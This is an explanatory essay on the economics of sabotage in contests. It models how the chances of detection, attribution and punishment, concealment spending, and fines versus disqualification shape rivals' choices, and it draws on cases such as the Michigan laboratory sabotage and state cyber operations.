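# Hidden sabotage in contests: detection, attribution and the choice between covert and overt disruption

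## Contests, sabotage and how a saboteur escapes punishment

Sabotage in a contest means trying to win by damaging a rival. Suppose two firms are racing to patent the same drug. Only one can hold the patent, and the loser doesn't get its research money back. Each firm can improve its chances by hiring more chemists or by paying someone to spoil the other firm's experiments. If the spoiled results look like ordinary bad luck, the victim may blame its own chemists for years. Economists have modelled the choice between these two kinds of spending since the 1980s, but their basic model is much less informative about cases where the victim never learns of the sabotage, or learns of it but cannot identify the culprit.

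*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, gives the usual definitions. In a contest, players compete for a prize by spending resources they cannot recover. An earlier overview with the same title (Amegashie, 2013) lists election campaigns, lawsuits, research races and wars as examples. Effort is spending that improves a player's own performance. Sabotage is a deliberate act that uses a player's own resources to lower a rival's chance of winning. With only two players, the saboteur gains all of the chance that the victim loses. With ten, the saboteur shares that gain with eight players who contributed nothing to the sabotage, which is why many models predict less sabotage in contests with more players.

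A contest success function is the formula that turns all players' efforts and sabotage into each player's probability of winning. A simple version of one that Amegashie sets out, for two players, is:

p₁ = (e₁ − s₂) / [(e₁ − s₂) + (e₂ − s₁)]

Here e is a player's effort and s is its sabotage, so e₁ − s₂ is what remains of player 1's work after player 2's sabotage. If both players put in 10 units of effort and neither sabotages, each wins with probability 0.5. If player 1 adds 4 more units of effort, its chance rises to 14/24, or about 0.58. If it puts those 4 units into sabotage instead, the rival's useful work falls to 6 and player 1's chance rises to 10/16, or 0.625. If both players use 4 extra units for sabotage, each again has a 0.5 chance of winning, but they have destroyed 8 units of work.

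In another version of the model that Amegashie describes, each player's output is its own effort, minus the rival's sabotage, plus a random term, and the player with the higher output wins. The random term represents luck, noise and measurement error. It makes hidden sabotage possible because a victim that sees only its own poor output cannot tell sabotage from bad luck. When the players are identical and a unit of sabotage costs as much as a unit of effort, total spending is the same with or without sabotage, so each unit of sabotage replaces a unit of productive effort. In practice, the two costs are seldom equal because saboteurs also risk punishment.

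Sabotage harms a rival's result, whereas cheating improves one's own by forbidden means. A runner who takes banned drugs is cheating but not sabotaging anyone, while a party that runs attack advertisements sabotages its opponent, usually without breaking any law. Chowdhury and Gürtler acknowledge that one act can be both, and cite the claim that the boxer Sonny Liston wore gloves smeared with a banned substance that irritated Muhammad Ali's eyes. The difference matters for detection because a laboratory can find doping by testing the cheater, whereas sabotage first shows in the victim's results, where it can be mistaken for the victim's own failure.

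### What the saboteur stands to gain

Chowdhury and Gürtler write a player's expected payoff as:

π = w₂ + p(e, s) × Δw − c(e, s)

The term w₂ is the losing prize, which the player gets in any case. The prize spread, Δw, is the gap between the winning and losing prizes, and p is the probability of winning. The last term, c, is the combined cost of the player's effort and sabotage. A player adds sabotage until the cost of one more unit equals the gain from it, which is the extra probability of winning times the prize spread.

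We can apply this formula to the earlier numbers, with a losing prize of 20, a winning prize of 120, and a cost of 1 for each unit of effort or sabotage. With 10 units of effort and no sabotage, a player expects 20 + 50 − 10 = 60. Four more units of effort raise that to about 64.3, while four units of sabotage instead raise it to 68.5, as long as the rival does not respond. Before counting any punishment, sabotage is therefore the best use of the money on these made-up figures.

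Punishment enters the model only through c, which Chowdhury and Gürtler allow to include the work of carrying out the sabotage, the cost of hiding it and the punishment if it comes to light. This is convenient for a general model, but it lets one number stand for very different situations. A certain fine of 3 and a fine of 20 imposed with probability 0.15 have the same expected penalty, meaning the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Players who care only about averages, as the survey assumes, would treat them alike. The two cases are very different for the victim, because the saboteur is always punished in the first and escapes punishment 85% of the time in the second.

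So the standard model has no separate variable for whether the victim noticed the sabotage, whom they blamed, or whether they dared to respond. Chowdhury and Gürtler's most obvious way to raise the cost of sabotage is to punish it more heavily when someone detects it, but the payoff formula doesn't specify how often that happens. Other models include a separate variable for the chance of detection.

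Secrecy also limits the evidence on sabotage. Amegashie calls sabotage "typically an illegal and hidden activity" and says this makes its extent and its victims hard to establish, which is why researchers turned to laboratory experiments. Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies outside sport. Most known cases are ones in which concealment failed, so they may not be representative of the rest.

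### Three steps to punishment

Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, points out that the certainty of punishment is a product of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the police catch an offender and the chance that a court convicts someone they have caught. For sabotage, the chain has three steps. Someone must detect the sabotage, someone must attribute it to the right actor, and whoever has the power to punish that actor must decide to do it.

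Suppose the victim detects half of all acts of sabotage, correctly attributes 60 per cent of those it detects, and punishes the culprit in half of the cases it gets right. The punishment probability is then:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

Out of 100 acts of sabotage, victims mistake 50 for normal bad luck. In 20 of the 50 they notice, they identify no culprit or the wrong one. In another 15, they know who did it but take no action. The remaining 15 are punished.

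A failure at any one step protects the saboteur, however well the others work. Perfect attribution would raise the probability of punishment in this example only to 0.25, because half of the acts would still go unnoticed and half of the known culprits would still go unpunished. The saboteur can look for the weakest step. Making the damage look like an accident is useful against a victim with excellent investigators, while a saboteur may hardly need to deceive a victim that is afraid of a fight.

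With a penalty of 20, a punishment probability of 0.15 lowers the saboteur's payoff in the earlier example by 3, to 65.5, which is still more than the 64.3 from honest extra effort. Effort becomes the better choice once the punishment probability passes about 0.21, so a modest improvement at one stage can change the decision. Real responses may not follow this multiplication exactly. Nagin notes that each stage can bring harms of its own, and that a person may lose friends and standing after an arrest whatever the court later decides. A firm or government under suspicion could suffer similarly without any formal penalty. Equal improvements at different stages may therefore deter by different amounts.

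A case from a cancer laboratory at the University of Michigan shows how slowly a victim can move through the steps. Heather Ames, a graduate student, kept finding mistakes in her experiments, and when she corrected them, new ones appeared. At first, she could plausibly blame her own work. According to The Scientist's *Two counts of misconduct*, her suspicion grew after the same experiments succeeded in her boyfriend's laboratory.

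Discovering the sabotage did not reveal who was responsible. Ross, the head of the laboratory, recalled in a written account that the detective regarded Ames as the main suspect and gave her a lie-detector test. Ames passed but stayed high on the list, because Ross thought that only the two of them knew the work well enough to do such complicated damage. Ross even wondered whether she might be doing it unconsciously. In April 2010, hidden cameras and a confession identified Vipul Bhrigu, a postdoctoral researcher in the same laboratory. Scientific American's *Lab Sabotage* says the footage showed him going through the refrigerator with a spray bottle of ethanol. Little India's *Research Sabotage* reported that Ames said he was among the last people she would have suspected.

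The third step followed when a court sentenced Bhrigu for malicious destruction of personal property. Moseman's *The Peculiar Case of a Postdoc Sabotaging His Colleague's Cell Cultures* compares this to the usual charge for vandalising a car, although the damage here was months of research. Bhrigu told *Nature* that he was jealous of others moving ahead and wanted to slow them down, which fits the economists' definition of sabotage fairly well. Without the cameras, Ames would most likely have been blamed for the sabotage or for poor laboratory work.

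In a similar case, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, alleges that an intern who was unhappy with how the company allocated resources tampered with the code of an AI model-training project in June and July 2024. The company dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), TechNode (2024) reported. Even with a named suspect, the size of the harm was disputed. Outsiders spoke of more than 8,000 graphics processors and losses in the tens of millions of dollars, but the company called those figures exaggerated, according to the South China Morning Post.

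### Covert or overt, cyber or physical

Sabotage by a state can be covert or overt, and it can be cyber or physical. All four combinations occur, but discussion tends to conflate the two distinctions. An act is covert if the state conceals or does not acknowledge its part in it, and overt if the state's part is known or soon will be. A cyber attack works through computers, data or software, while a physical attack works through means such as bombs, drones, fire or a bottle of ethanol.

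- Covert and cyber: hackers stole data from Sony and demanded that it withhold a film, and North Korea, the main suspect, denied involvement.
- Covert and physical: Bhrigu poisoned his colleague's cell cultures with ethanol.
- Overt and cyber: in March 2026 the top US general said publicly that Cyber Command had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors, as reported in The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*.
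- Overt and physical: Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the one in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

The Sony case comes from *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016), which also distinguishes clandestine from covert operations. US military and intelligence agencies call an operation clandestine when they hide the act while planning it and carrying it out, and covert when they hide who is behind it. Nearly every cyber attack has to be clandestine at first, since a victim with advance warning could fix the vulnerability. Whether to claim responsibility afterwards is a political choice. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers, put its own logo on the websites it broke into. Poznansky and Perkoski expect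 attackers to claim credit least often when they do not need the target to change its behaviour. Sabotage in a race usually fits that description, because the rival falls behind whether or not it knows who was responsible.

Of the three steps, hiding the act hinders detection, while hiding the saboteur's identity hinders attribution and can also make a victim slower to punish a culprit it has privately identified. Deniability comes from this second kind of concealment. It is the saboteur's ability to avoid punishment because its responsibility is unknown, unproven or not publicly acknowledged. Sony knew it had been attacked, so North Korea's denial could protect the country only against attribution and punishment.

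Some acts are partly covert and partly overt. After the US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, President Trump said that the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise we have". He did not say what the expertise was, but former officials and outside experts told Axios that the blackout looked like a cyber operation (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). Lawfare calls Trump's claim of credit unprecedented and sees a wider shift towards public acknowledgement in the strikes on Iran that followed. Open claims can also be inaccurate. The Revolutionary Guards named the Bahrain data centre as their target, but RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike.

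A secret hack differs from an open missile strike in both means and secrecy, so either difference could explain why a state might prefer the hack. The hack may appeal because nobody can prove who did it, or because it kills no one and the victim can repair the damage. To measure the value of deniability alone, one would have to compare a secret hack with one that the attacker admits, or an open strike with an explosion that nobody claims.

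## How the chance of being caught changes the amount of sabotage

Chowdhury and Gürtler write the point at which a player stops adding sabotage as:

∂p/∂s × Δw = ∂c/∂s

The left side is the gain from one more unit of sabotage, and the right side is its cost. Narrowing the gap between the payoffs for winning and losing therefore reduces sabotage, as does raising the cost of the last unit.

Spanish football offers a rough test of how the size of the prize affects sabotage. The economists Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders and committed more fouls, which researchers in this field count as sabotage. Referees watched the matches before and after the change, so the result concerns the size of the prize and not the chance of getting caught.

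On the cost side, Chowdhury and Gürtler refer to an argument by the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Becker assumed that a person commits a crime if the gain exceeds the expected penalty and other costs combined.

That determines whether a contestant sabotages at all. The amount depends on how much the expected penalty rises with each extra unit of sabotage. If a heavy penalty is equally likely after a small attack and a large one, it adds nothing to the right side of the condition, so it gives a saboteur who has already started no reason to stop.

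### A worked example

The model below is an original illustration and doesn't come from the literature. Two equally able rivals compete for a prize worth V, and the loser gets nothing. Each chooses an amount of effort, x, and an amount of sabotage, s, without seeing the other's choice. Player 1 wins with probability:

p₁ = x₁(1 + s₁) / [x₁(1 + s₁) + x₂(1 + s₂)]

In this formula, sabotage multiplies the saboteur's own effort, which is equivalent to reducing the rival's. Dividing the numerator and denominator by (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂) leaves player 1 with x₁/(1 + s₂) units of useful effort and player 2 with x₂/(1 + s₁). If player 1 uses 4 units of sabotage, only a fifth of player 2's effort counts.

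A unit of effort costs 1 and a unit of sabotage costs c. The punishment probability is δs, so each unit of sabotage adds δ to it. A saboteur who is unlucky pays a fine, F, which does not go to the rival. (Disqualification works differently, because it costs the saboteur only a prize it would have won.) The single number δ combines detection, attribution and the decision to punish, so chances of 50%, 40% and 50% at those steps make it 0.1. Player 1's payoff is:

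π₁ = p₁V − x₁ − (c + δF)s₁

One more unit of effort raises player 1's chance of winning by p₁(1 − p₁)/x₁, and one more unit of sabotage raises it by p₁(1 − p₁)/(1 + s₁). Equal rivals end up with equal chances, so p₁(1 − p₁) is ¼. Setting the gain from each kind of spending equal to its cost gives:

V/(4x) = 1, so x = V/4

V/[4(1 + s)] = c + δF, so s = V/[4(c + δF)] − 1

If the second formula gives a negative number, the rivals do not sabotage at all. These conditions rule out only small improvements, but larger changes of plan do not pay either. With a prize of 100, a sabotage cost of 5 and a fine of 50, the results are:

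| δ | Full cost of a unit of sabotage (c + δF) | Sabotage by each rival | Effort by each rival | Useful effort left to each | Punishment probability for each | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.5 | 25 | 10 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Each rival wins half the time in all three rows. With no risk of punishment, each spends 20 on sabotage, and their efforts cancel out. When δ is 0.1, each spends 7.5 on sabotage and expects to pay 7.5 in fines. That total of 15 is less than 20, so both are better off than with no risk of punishment. When δ is 0.4, the threat of a fine deters both rivals, so they spend nothing on sabotage or fines.

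The number of punishments is a poor guide to the amount of sabotage. It is zero both in the top row, where four fifths of all work is wasted, and in the bottom row, where there is no sabotage.

A victim can also raise the ordinary cost of sabotage, c. In the example, raising the cost of each unit from 5 to 10 reduces sabotage by the same amount as raising δ from 0 to 0.1. The economist Edward Lazear proposed keeping contestants physically apart to raise this cost. According to Amegashie's overview, Lazear pointed to the telephone company AT&T, which before its break-up usually picked its president from its subsidiaries. Candidates who all worked at head office seemed to sabotage each other more. Distance reduces sabotage even if nobody ever identifies a saboteur.

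A larger prize weakens this deterrence. The rivals in the example begin to sabotage once V exceeds 4(c + δF), which is 20 when δ is 0, 40 when it is 0.1 and 100 when it is 0.4. If the prize doubles from 100 to 200, a δ of 0.4 no longer deters them, and each rival buys one unit of sabotage. Preventing this would take a δ of 0.9. If punishment is impossible, the rivals gain nothing from the larger prize. Each puts in 50 units of effort and buys 9 units of sabotage, and its payoff is still 5.

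### Why deniability can hurt both sides

Each rival has a reason to seek deniability because it gains by being the only one to have it, even though both are poorer when both have it. Suppose both start with a δ of 0.1 and a payoff of 10. Player 1 then finds a way to disguise its work, so that victims correctly attribute 24% of the sabotage they detect instead of 40%. Its δ falls to 0.06, and the full cost of a unit of its sabotage falls from 10 to 8.

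With unequal costs, the same model gives player 1 a winning probability of k₂/(k₁ + k₂), where k is each side's full cost of a unit of sabotage. Here that is 10/18, or about 56%. Player 1's payoff rises to 14.2 and its rival's falls to 5.1. If the rival becomes equally hard to identify, both payoffs are 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by being harder to identify whatever the other does, but when both do so they get 8 each instead of 10.

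The model's simple solution can fail when one rival has a bigger advantage. If one rival could sabotage without risk while the other still faced a δ of 0.1, the formulas would give the exposed rival a payoff of about −1, so it would do better to drop out. But its opponent would then have little reason to spend so much, and the contest might be worth entering again.

Effort stays at 25 throughout because of the formula for p₁, and we should not expect this in general. Amegashie's overview includes a model in which sabotage is subtracted from the rival's output and costs the same as effort. In that model sabotage merely replaces effort, so equal rivals are no worse off than if sabotage were impossible. Sabotage instead hurts whoever wanted the work the rivals would have done, such as an employer or the future users of a drug.

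How much deniability hurts the rivals themselves depends on how sabotage combines with effort. *Additive Multi-Effort Contests* (Hausken, 2016) studies players who can use several kinds of effort whose effects add up. In the case Hausken solved exactly, extra kinds of effort gave the players higher payoffs and wasted less of the prize, the reverse of earlier findings for efforts that multiply each other.

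Multiplication seems right for sabotage that spoils a share of whatever the rival does, such as a contaminated chemical that ruins half of all experiments. The worked example uses it, and *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* (2024) studies it in a workplace tournament. Subtraction better describes a fire that destroys one warehouse. I would trust the prisoner's dilemma more for the chemical than for the fire.

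### When a larger attack is no easier to catch

So far, every extra unit of sabotage has raised the chance of punishment, but in some attacks most of the risk comes from getting in. A burglar who has to get past a guard runs most of the risk at the door, and once inside can wreck twenty machines with little more risk than wrecking one. By contrast, the researcher who kept spoiling a colleague's cell cultures at the University of Michigan risked being filmed by a hidden camera every time he went to the refrigerator.

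To model the burglar, suppose that any amount of sabotage brings the same probability of punishment, q. The expected fine, qF, is then the same for 1 unit as for 10, so it does not affect how much a rival buys once they decide to sabotage. If both rivals sabotage, each buys V/(4c) − 1 units, which is 4 with the earlier figures. An expected fine of 4, such as an 8% chance of paying 50, leaves that amount unchanged but lowers each rival's payoff from 5 to 1.

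A fixed risk of punishment can still stop the rivals from sabotaging at all. If neither sabotages, each puts in 25 units of effort and has a payoff of 25. If one decides to cheat, its best plan is to cut its effort to about 19.1 and add about 2.8 units of sabotage, which raises its chance of winning to 74%. Its payoff before any fine is then about 41.3, a gain of 16.3. Both rivals will therefore refrain from sabotage only if the expected fine is at least about 16.3. With a fine of 50, the probability of punishment must be at least about one in three.

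When the expected fine is between 5 and 16.3, there is no stable pattern of this kind. Either rival could gain by sabotaging if both were honest, but if both sabotaged, each would lose money and do better to quit. With an expected fine of 10, for example, a lone saboteur gains 6.3, while two saboteurs lose 5 each. Each rival could exploit the other's choice if it were predictable, so we should expect both to choose unpredictably.

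Economists use the term marginal deterrence for penalties that give an offender a reason to stop at a smaller offence. A fixed risk of exposure gives no such reason. Many real cases probably fall between a fixed risk and one that rises steadily with the amount of sabotage. If each act carries an independent 10% chance of exposure, the total chance is 10% after one act, 41% after five and 65% after ten. With a fine of 50, the first act adds 5 to the expected fine, while the tenth adds less than 2. A saboteur who has already taken most of the risk therefore has little to lose by continuing, unless exposure partway through would end the campaign and forfeit the gains still to come.

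Judo's rules penalise certain defensive moves that hinder an opponent's attack, and a change in 2009 let each fighter commit one such offence without penalty. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter compared the 2007 and 2009 world championships, using a dataset of 1,422 fights described in Amegashie's overview, and found a considerable increase in these offences. This fits the idea that people respond to the penalty for a first act of sabotage. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because fighters commit these offences in front of a referee and the new rule changed the penalty, not the chance of detection.

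Even when sabotage happens in open view, an accusation often doesn't end in a guilty verdict. British horse racing had 2,564 alleged cases of interference in 2010, such as one horse forcing another off its line, and 847 of them (about 33%) ended in a guilty verdict, according to figures from Brown and Chowdhury that the same overview cites. These figures don't show what share of real saboteurs escaped punishment, because some of the other accusations were presumably false and any unreported interference is left out.

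### Sabotage the rival sees and sabotage it can only expect

Sabotage can change how hard the victim works, but only if the victim knows or suspects that it has happened. In a model by Matthias Kräkel (2005), which Chowdhury and Gürtler summarise, players first choose whether to help or sabotage each other, then see these choices and decide how much effort to make. Kräkel found that a player may want to help its opponent, because both can save effort when the contest is lopsided. If sabotage turns a lopsided contest into a close one, both have to work harder for the rest of it.

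The worked example shows both reactions. Each rival's effort is V × p × (1 − p) if it knows about the damage. This effort is 25 when the rivals are evenly matched and 18.75 when one has a 75% chance of winning. The figures below leave out the cost of the sabotage and any punishment.

Suppose player 1 makes an equal rival's effort only a third as effective. If the rival sees the damage before deciding how hard to work, it becomes discouraged, both put in 18.75, and player 1's payoff is 56.3. If the rival suspects nothing, it still puts in 25, and player 1's payoff is only 50.6. Player 1 would therefore prefer the rival to see the damage, as long as the rival cannot show who caused it. That is unlikely with only two contestants, because player 1 is the obvious suspect, but more likely when the saboteur has several competitors.

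A player who is behind, by contrast, prefers to hide its sabotage, even when nobody would punish it. Suppose that player 2's work counts for three times as much as player 1's, and player 1 uses sabotage to wipe out that advantage. If player 2 notices that the contest is now even, it raises its effort from 18.75 to 25, and player 1's payoff is 25. If player 2 doesn't notice, it keeps its effort at 18.75, and player 1's payoff is 32.1.

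These gains from secrecy depend on surprise, and a rival that understands the contest will soon expect sabotage even when it sees none. In the first row of the table, each side correctly expects four units of sabotage from the other. The victim then bases its effort on the sabotage it expects, not the sabotage that occurs, so a player who holds back does not change the victim's effort. Kräkel's helpful contestant would have the same problem if its opponent could not see the help.

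When rivals are equal, it matters very little whether the sabotage is visible. If both choose sabotage openly in a first stage and effort in a second, the worked example gives the same amounts as in the table. Effort peaks when the two are evenly matched, so a slight advantage to either side barely changes it. Visibility matters when one side is well ahead, or when being seen makes punishment more likely.

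In the two-stage model of *Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012), players also choose sabotage before effort, but sabotage works by making effort harder for the rival. Players do not sabotage when the prize is below a certain threshold. Above it, a larger prize increases sabotage but not effort. The worked example has a similar threshold, although effort keeps rising above it. In both models, the ratio of sabotage to effort grows with the prize, which suggests that secrecy would do the most damage in contests with the largest prizes.

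Potential victims can use secrecy too. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken ran laboratory contests with three players and found that those who led before the final round suffered the most sabotage. Expecting this, players worked less hard early on. When the experimenters kept the interim results secret, players didn't know whom to attack and worked harder early on, as Chowdhury and Gürtler report. A firm that hides its progress may therefore lose less to sabotage than one that announces every success. This protection is weaker with two contestants, because a saboteur has only one possible target whatever the score.

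Someone with limited power to punish also has to choose when to use it. Klunover (2023), in *Punishment for sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, models a contest with three players and two rounds in which the organiser can punish only one saboteur, in only one round. The organiser should wait for the second round, even if she could have punished several players in the first. Klunover advises managers with limited authority to ignore sabotage by workers early in their careers and punish those close to promotion. This advice is hard to follow when sabotage is hidden, because the evidence may not appear until after the promotion.

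More recent papers mostly study other kinds of uncertainty and conflict. In Baik and Lee's *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025), two groups compete for a prize that some of their members may not want, and a member can sabotage its own group. The players choose effort and sabotage at the same time, so nobody can observe sabotage and react to it. According to App State's *Faculty research published in the Journal of Public Economic Theory*, either the member who values the prize most works for the group or the member who values it least sabotages the group.

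Jonathan Stäbler's dissertation, *Destructive behavior in competitive settings* (2024), examines whether an organiser should reveal the number of competitors when players are unsure of it. The players' uncertainty in this setting does not extend to whether one of them has already sabotaged the others.

Models with simultaneous choices capture the fact that a victim of hidden sabotage cannot react in time, but in these models the victim can usually work out exactly how much sabotage to expect. A real victim may expect none and blame its own staff for the damage, or expect a lot and accuse an honest rival. To model those mistakes, we would need to give the victim a belief that can be wrong and noisy evidence for revising it.

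### Paying to stay hidden

A saboteur can also put more resources into hiding to reduce the chance of being caught, and therefore the expected punishment. Chowdhury and Gürtler use a single cost term, which does not capture this trade-off.

We can add this choice to the worked example. Suppose a rival can spend an extra amount, a, on hiding each unit of sabotage, and that this lowers δ from its starting value, δ₀, to δ₀/(1 + a). Spending 1 on concealment halves the risk, and spending 3 cuts it to a quarter. The full cost of a unit of sabotage is now:

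c + a + δ₀F/(1 + a)

The full cost is lowest at a = √(δ₀F) − 1, where it equals c + 2√(δ₀F) − 1. These formulas apply when δ₀F is at least 1, since below that any hiding raises the full cost.

A δ₀ of 0.4 and a fine of 50 stopped all sabotage when saboteurs could not conceal it. When they can, a saboteur spends about 3.5 per unit on concealment, which lowers δ, the chance of being caught, to about 0.09. The full cost of a unit of sabotage falls from 25 to 12.9, so each rival commits 0.93 units and has a payoff of 12.9 instead of 25.

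Doubling the fine to 100 reduces sabotage only to 0.5 units, because the saboteur responds by spending more on concealment and δ falls further, to about 0.06. Stopping sabotage completely would require a fine of about 276, more than five times the amount that was enough when nobody could hide. The exact figures depend on the formula for concealment, but whatever the formula, a heavier fine gives the saboteur more reason to hide, which offsets some of the fine's deterrent effect.

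Concealment can also be a one-off purchase, such as a method of attack that no investigator can trace. If δ is 0.4 in the original example, so that both rivals are honest, either would pay up to 16.3 for such a method, the same amount a lone saboteur gained earlier. The buyer then has no need to limit the damage to avoid punishment, so one-off concealment encourages larger attacks than concealment that costs extra for every act.

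Some sabotage is easy to hide because it leaves little evidence. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a system at Microsoft that ranked employees against each other, with bonuses for those at the top and a risk of losing their jobs for those at the bottom. Some employees withheld information to keep colleagues from getting ahead of them. A saboteur who does this can claim that they forgot or were busy. Withholding information may do less harm than deleting a colleague's files, but a saboteur who fears punishment could still prefer it.

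Potential victims also spend money on defending themselves. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a survey from 2005 in which American firms put 8% to 24% of their IT budgets into data security. Not all of this spending was protection against rivals, but any that was should count as a cost of sabotage, even in years when no one attacked. In 2015, they noted that economists had not yet studied such defences in models of sabotage contests.

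## Fines, disqualification and revenge: models and experiments

In the worked example, the punishment for sabotage was a fixed fine. Sports bodies often take away the medal instead, and victims who cannot turn to a referee may take revenge. Some of these punishments deter hidden sabotage at a much lower probability of punishment than others.

### A fine or the loss of the prize

Two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. One of them can pay 5 for an act of sabotage that raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7. The extra chance is worth 20, so the saboteur gains 15 if it escapes punishment. A fine of 50 removes the gain when the punishment probability, q, is high enough:

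50q > 15, so q > 0.3

With disqualification, the saboteur keeps the prize only if it wins and also escapes punishment, so its payoff is 0.7 × (1 − q) × 100 − 5. An honest rival expects 50. Honesty is the better choice when:

70q > 15, so q > 0.21

The gap between the two punishments grows with the prize:

| Prize | Gain from unpunished sabotage | q needed with a fine of 50 | q needed with disqualification |
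|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 195 | no value is enough | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 1,995 | no value is enough | 0.285 |

With a prize of 1,000, a saboteur who is certain to pay the fine still makes a profit of 145. Disqualification keeps working because the penalty grows with the prize. The probability of detection needed to deter sabotage never exceeds 2/7 (about 0.286), however large the prize. This limit is the extra chance of winning that sabotage gives, 0.2, divided by the saboteur's total chance of winning, 0.7.

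Disqualification deters an underdog less than a favourite because the underdog has a smaller chance of winning to lose. If one rival starts with a 0.7 chance of winning and the other with 0.3, and either can spend 5 on sabotage to raise its chance by 0.2, disqualification deters the favourite once q, the probability of being caught, passes 0.17. It deters the underdog only once q passes 0.3. For a contestant with a 0.05 chance of winning, q must pass 0.6. A fine of 50 deters all three once q passes 0.3.

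Losing the prize also deters only people who want it, and someone who sabotages for status may not care about a forfeited bonus. In an experiment by Charness, Masclet and Villeval, which Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, participants earned a fixed wage whatever their rank. When the experimenters told them their relative performance and let them pay to damage other people's results, effort ended up significantly lower than with the same feedback and no option to sabotage.

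Disqualification also requires someone who controls the prize, such as a league that can take back a trophy. Nobody can take back a victory on the battlefield, or easily return the customers a firm won while its rival was repairing sabotaged machines. In such contests the penalty has to be something other than losing the prize, so it doesn't automatically grow with the prize. If the probability of punishment is 0.3, the fine needed to deter sabotage is 50 for a prize of 100, 650 for a prize of 1,000 and 6,650 for a prize of 10,000. Few saboteurs could pay 6,650, and winning may make a saboteur harder to punish. I think this is the main reason to be careful about applying results from sport to rivalries between governments.

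### When research on cheating applies to sabotage

Most models of disqualification are about cheating rather than sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler call the two analytically similar, and with two contestants they can have the same effect on the chance of winning. In Wu and Bayer's *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025), cheating multiplies the value of a player's own effort. If both players put in 10 units of effort and one doubles the value of its own by cheating, its share of the prize is 20/30, or two thirds. If it instead halved the value of its rival's effort by sabotage, its share would be 10/15, also two thirds. Any result that depends only on these shares and the chance of punishment therefore applies to both cheating and sabotage.

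Doubling one's own effort and halving a rival's are no longer equivalent when there is a third contestant. With three players at 10 units each, doubling one's own effort raises the chance of winning from 0.33 to 0.5. Halving one rival's effort raises it only to 0.4, and raises the third player's chance equally. A penalty just large enough to stop cheating in a large contest would therefore be more than enough to stop an equally costly act of sabotage against one rival.

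Detection also differs between cheating and sabotage. Models of cheating often contain an "audit probability", the chance that the organiser checks a contestant. We can treat this as the probability of punishment for sabotage only if the audit would uncover the sabotage. Routine checks of laboratory access records might reveal it even when the victim suspects nothing, but a blood test of the saboteur would not.

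### Giving the prize to the runner-up

An organiser who disqualifies the winner can leave first place empty or promote the runner-up. Curry and Mongrain (2009), in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, study how an organiser can use the prizes to reduce the cost of monitoring. They find that promoting the runner-up reduces the monitoring needed to keep contestants honest.

The earlier example shows why. If both rivals sabotage, their attacks cancel out and each again has a 0.5 chance of winning. Let the organiser catch each saboteur with probability 0.25, independently of the other. With a prize of 100, one rival's expected payoffs are:

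| The other rival | This rival | First place left empty | Runner-up promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 50 | 50 |
| Honest | Sabotages | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Sabotages | Honest | 30 | 47.5 |
| Sabotages | Sabotages | 32.5 | 41.9 |

When the organiser leaves first place empty, each rival does best by copying the other. This creates multiple equilibria, because both may stay honest, but both will sabotage if each expects the other to. Curry and Mongrain found that promoting the runner-up reduces this problem. In the table, promotion is worth 17.5 to an honest rival who faces a saboteur, which makes honesty the better choice whatever the other does. To rule out mutual sabotage, the organiser would have to catch 30% of saboteurs without promotion, but only about 21% with it.

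Curry and Mongrain also advise monitoring the winner more than the loser. If the only penalty is losing the prize, a loser has nothing to forfeit, so in this example checking only the winner would deter just as well with half as many checks. They also suggest giving prizes to contestants who do not win, which narrows the gap between winning and losing.

These results apply better to cheating than to sabotage. In a large contest, the victim may have fallen from first place to fifth, so promoting the runner-up rewards a bystander and leaves the victim's work ruined. The prospect of promotion gives the runner-up a reason to investigate the winner, which is useful when sabotage is hidden, but also a reason to plant evidence. The results in the table depend on the organiser never punishing an honest winner, which may not hold when a prize of 100 is at stake.

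Promotion is also of little use if the truth comes out years later. Doping has the same problem, since tests that can detect a drug often arrive only after the athletes who used it have retired. Wu (2019) proposed a fund that athletes can draw on only well after their careers end, and only if they have never been caught doping. Unlike a ban, the fund does not become a weaker deterrent as retirement approaches. In a laboratory version of a sporting contest, it compared favourably with traditional policies in both preventing doping and the quality of the contests. An employer could use the same idea against sabotage by holding back part of a bonus for several years. Rivals with no common employer would need to trust a third party to hold the money.

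### Whom to check, and how often

In *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments*, Stowe found that the leader has more incentive to cheat when checks are rare. The underdog is more likely to cheat only when checks are common, even though it has less to lose from disqualification.

A made-up example with an ordinary fine produces the same pattern. The leader wins 80% of the time if neither player sabotages or if both do. Her chance rises to 90% if only she sabotages and falls to 50% if only her opponent does. With a prize of 100, sabotage is worth 10 to her against an honest opponent and 30 against a saboteur, whose attack it cancels. The values are reversed for the trailing player, whose sabotage is worth 30 against an honest leader and 10 against one who sabotages.

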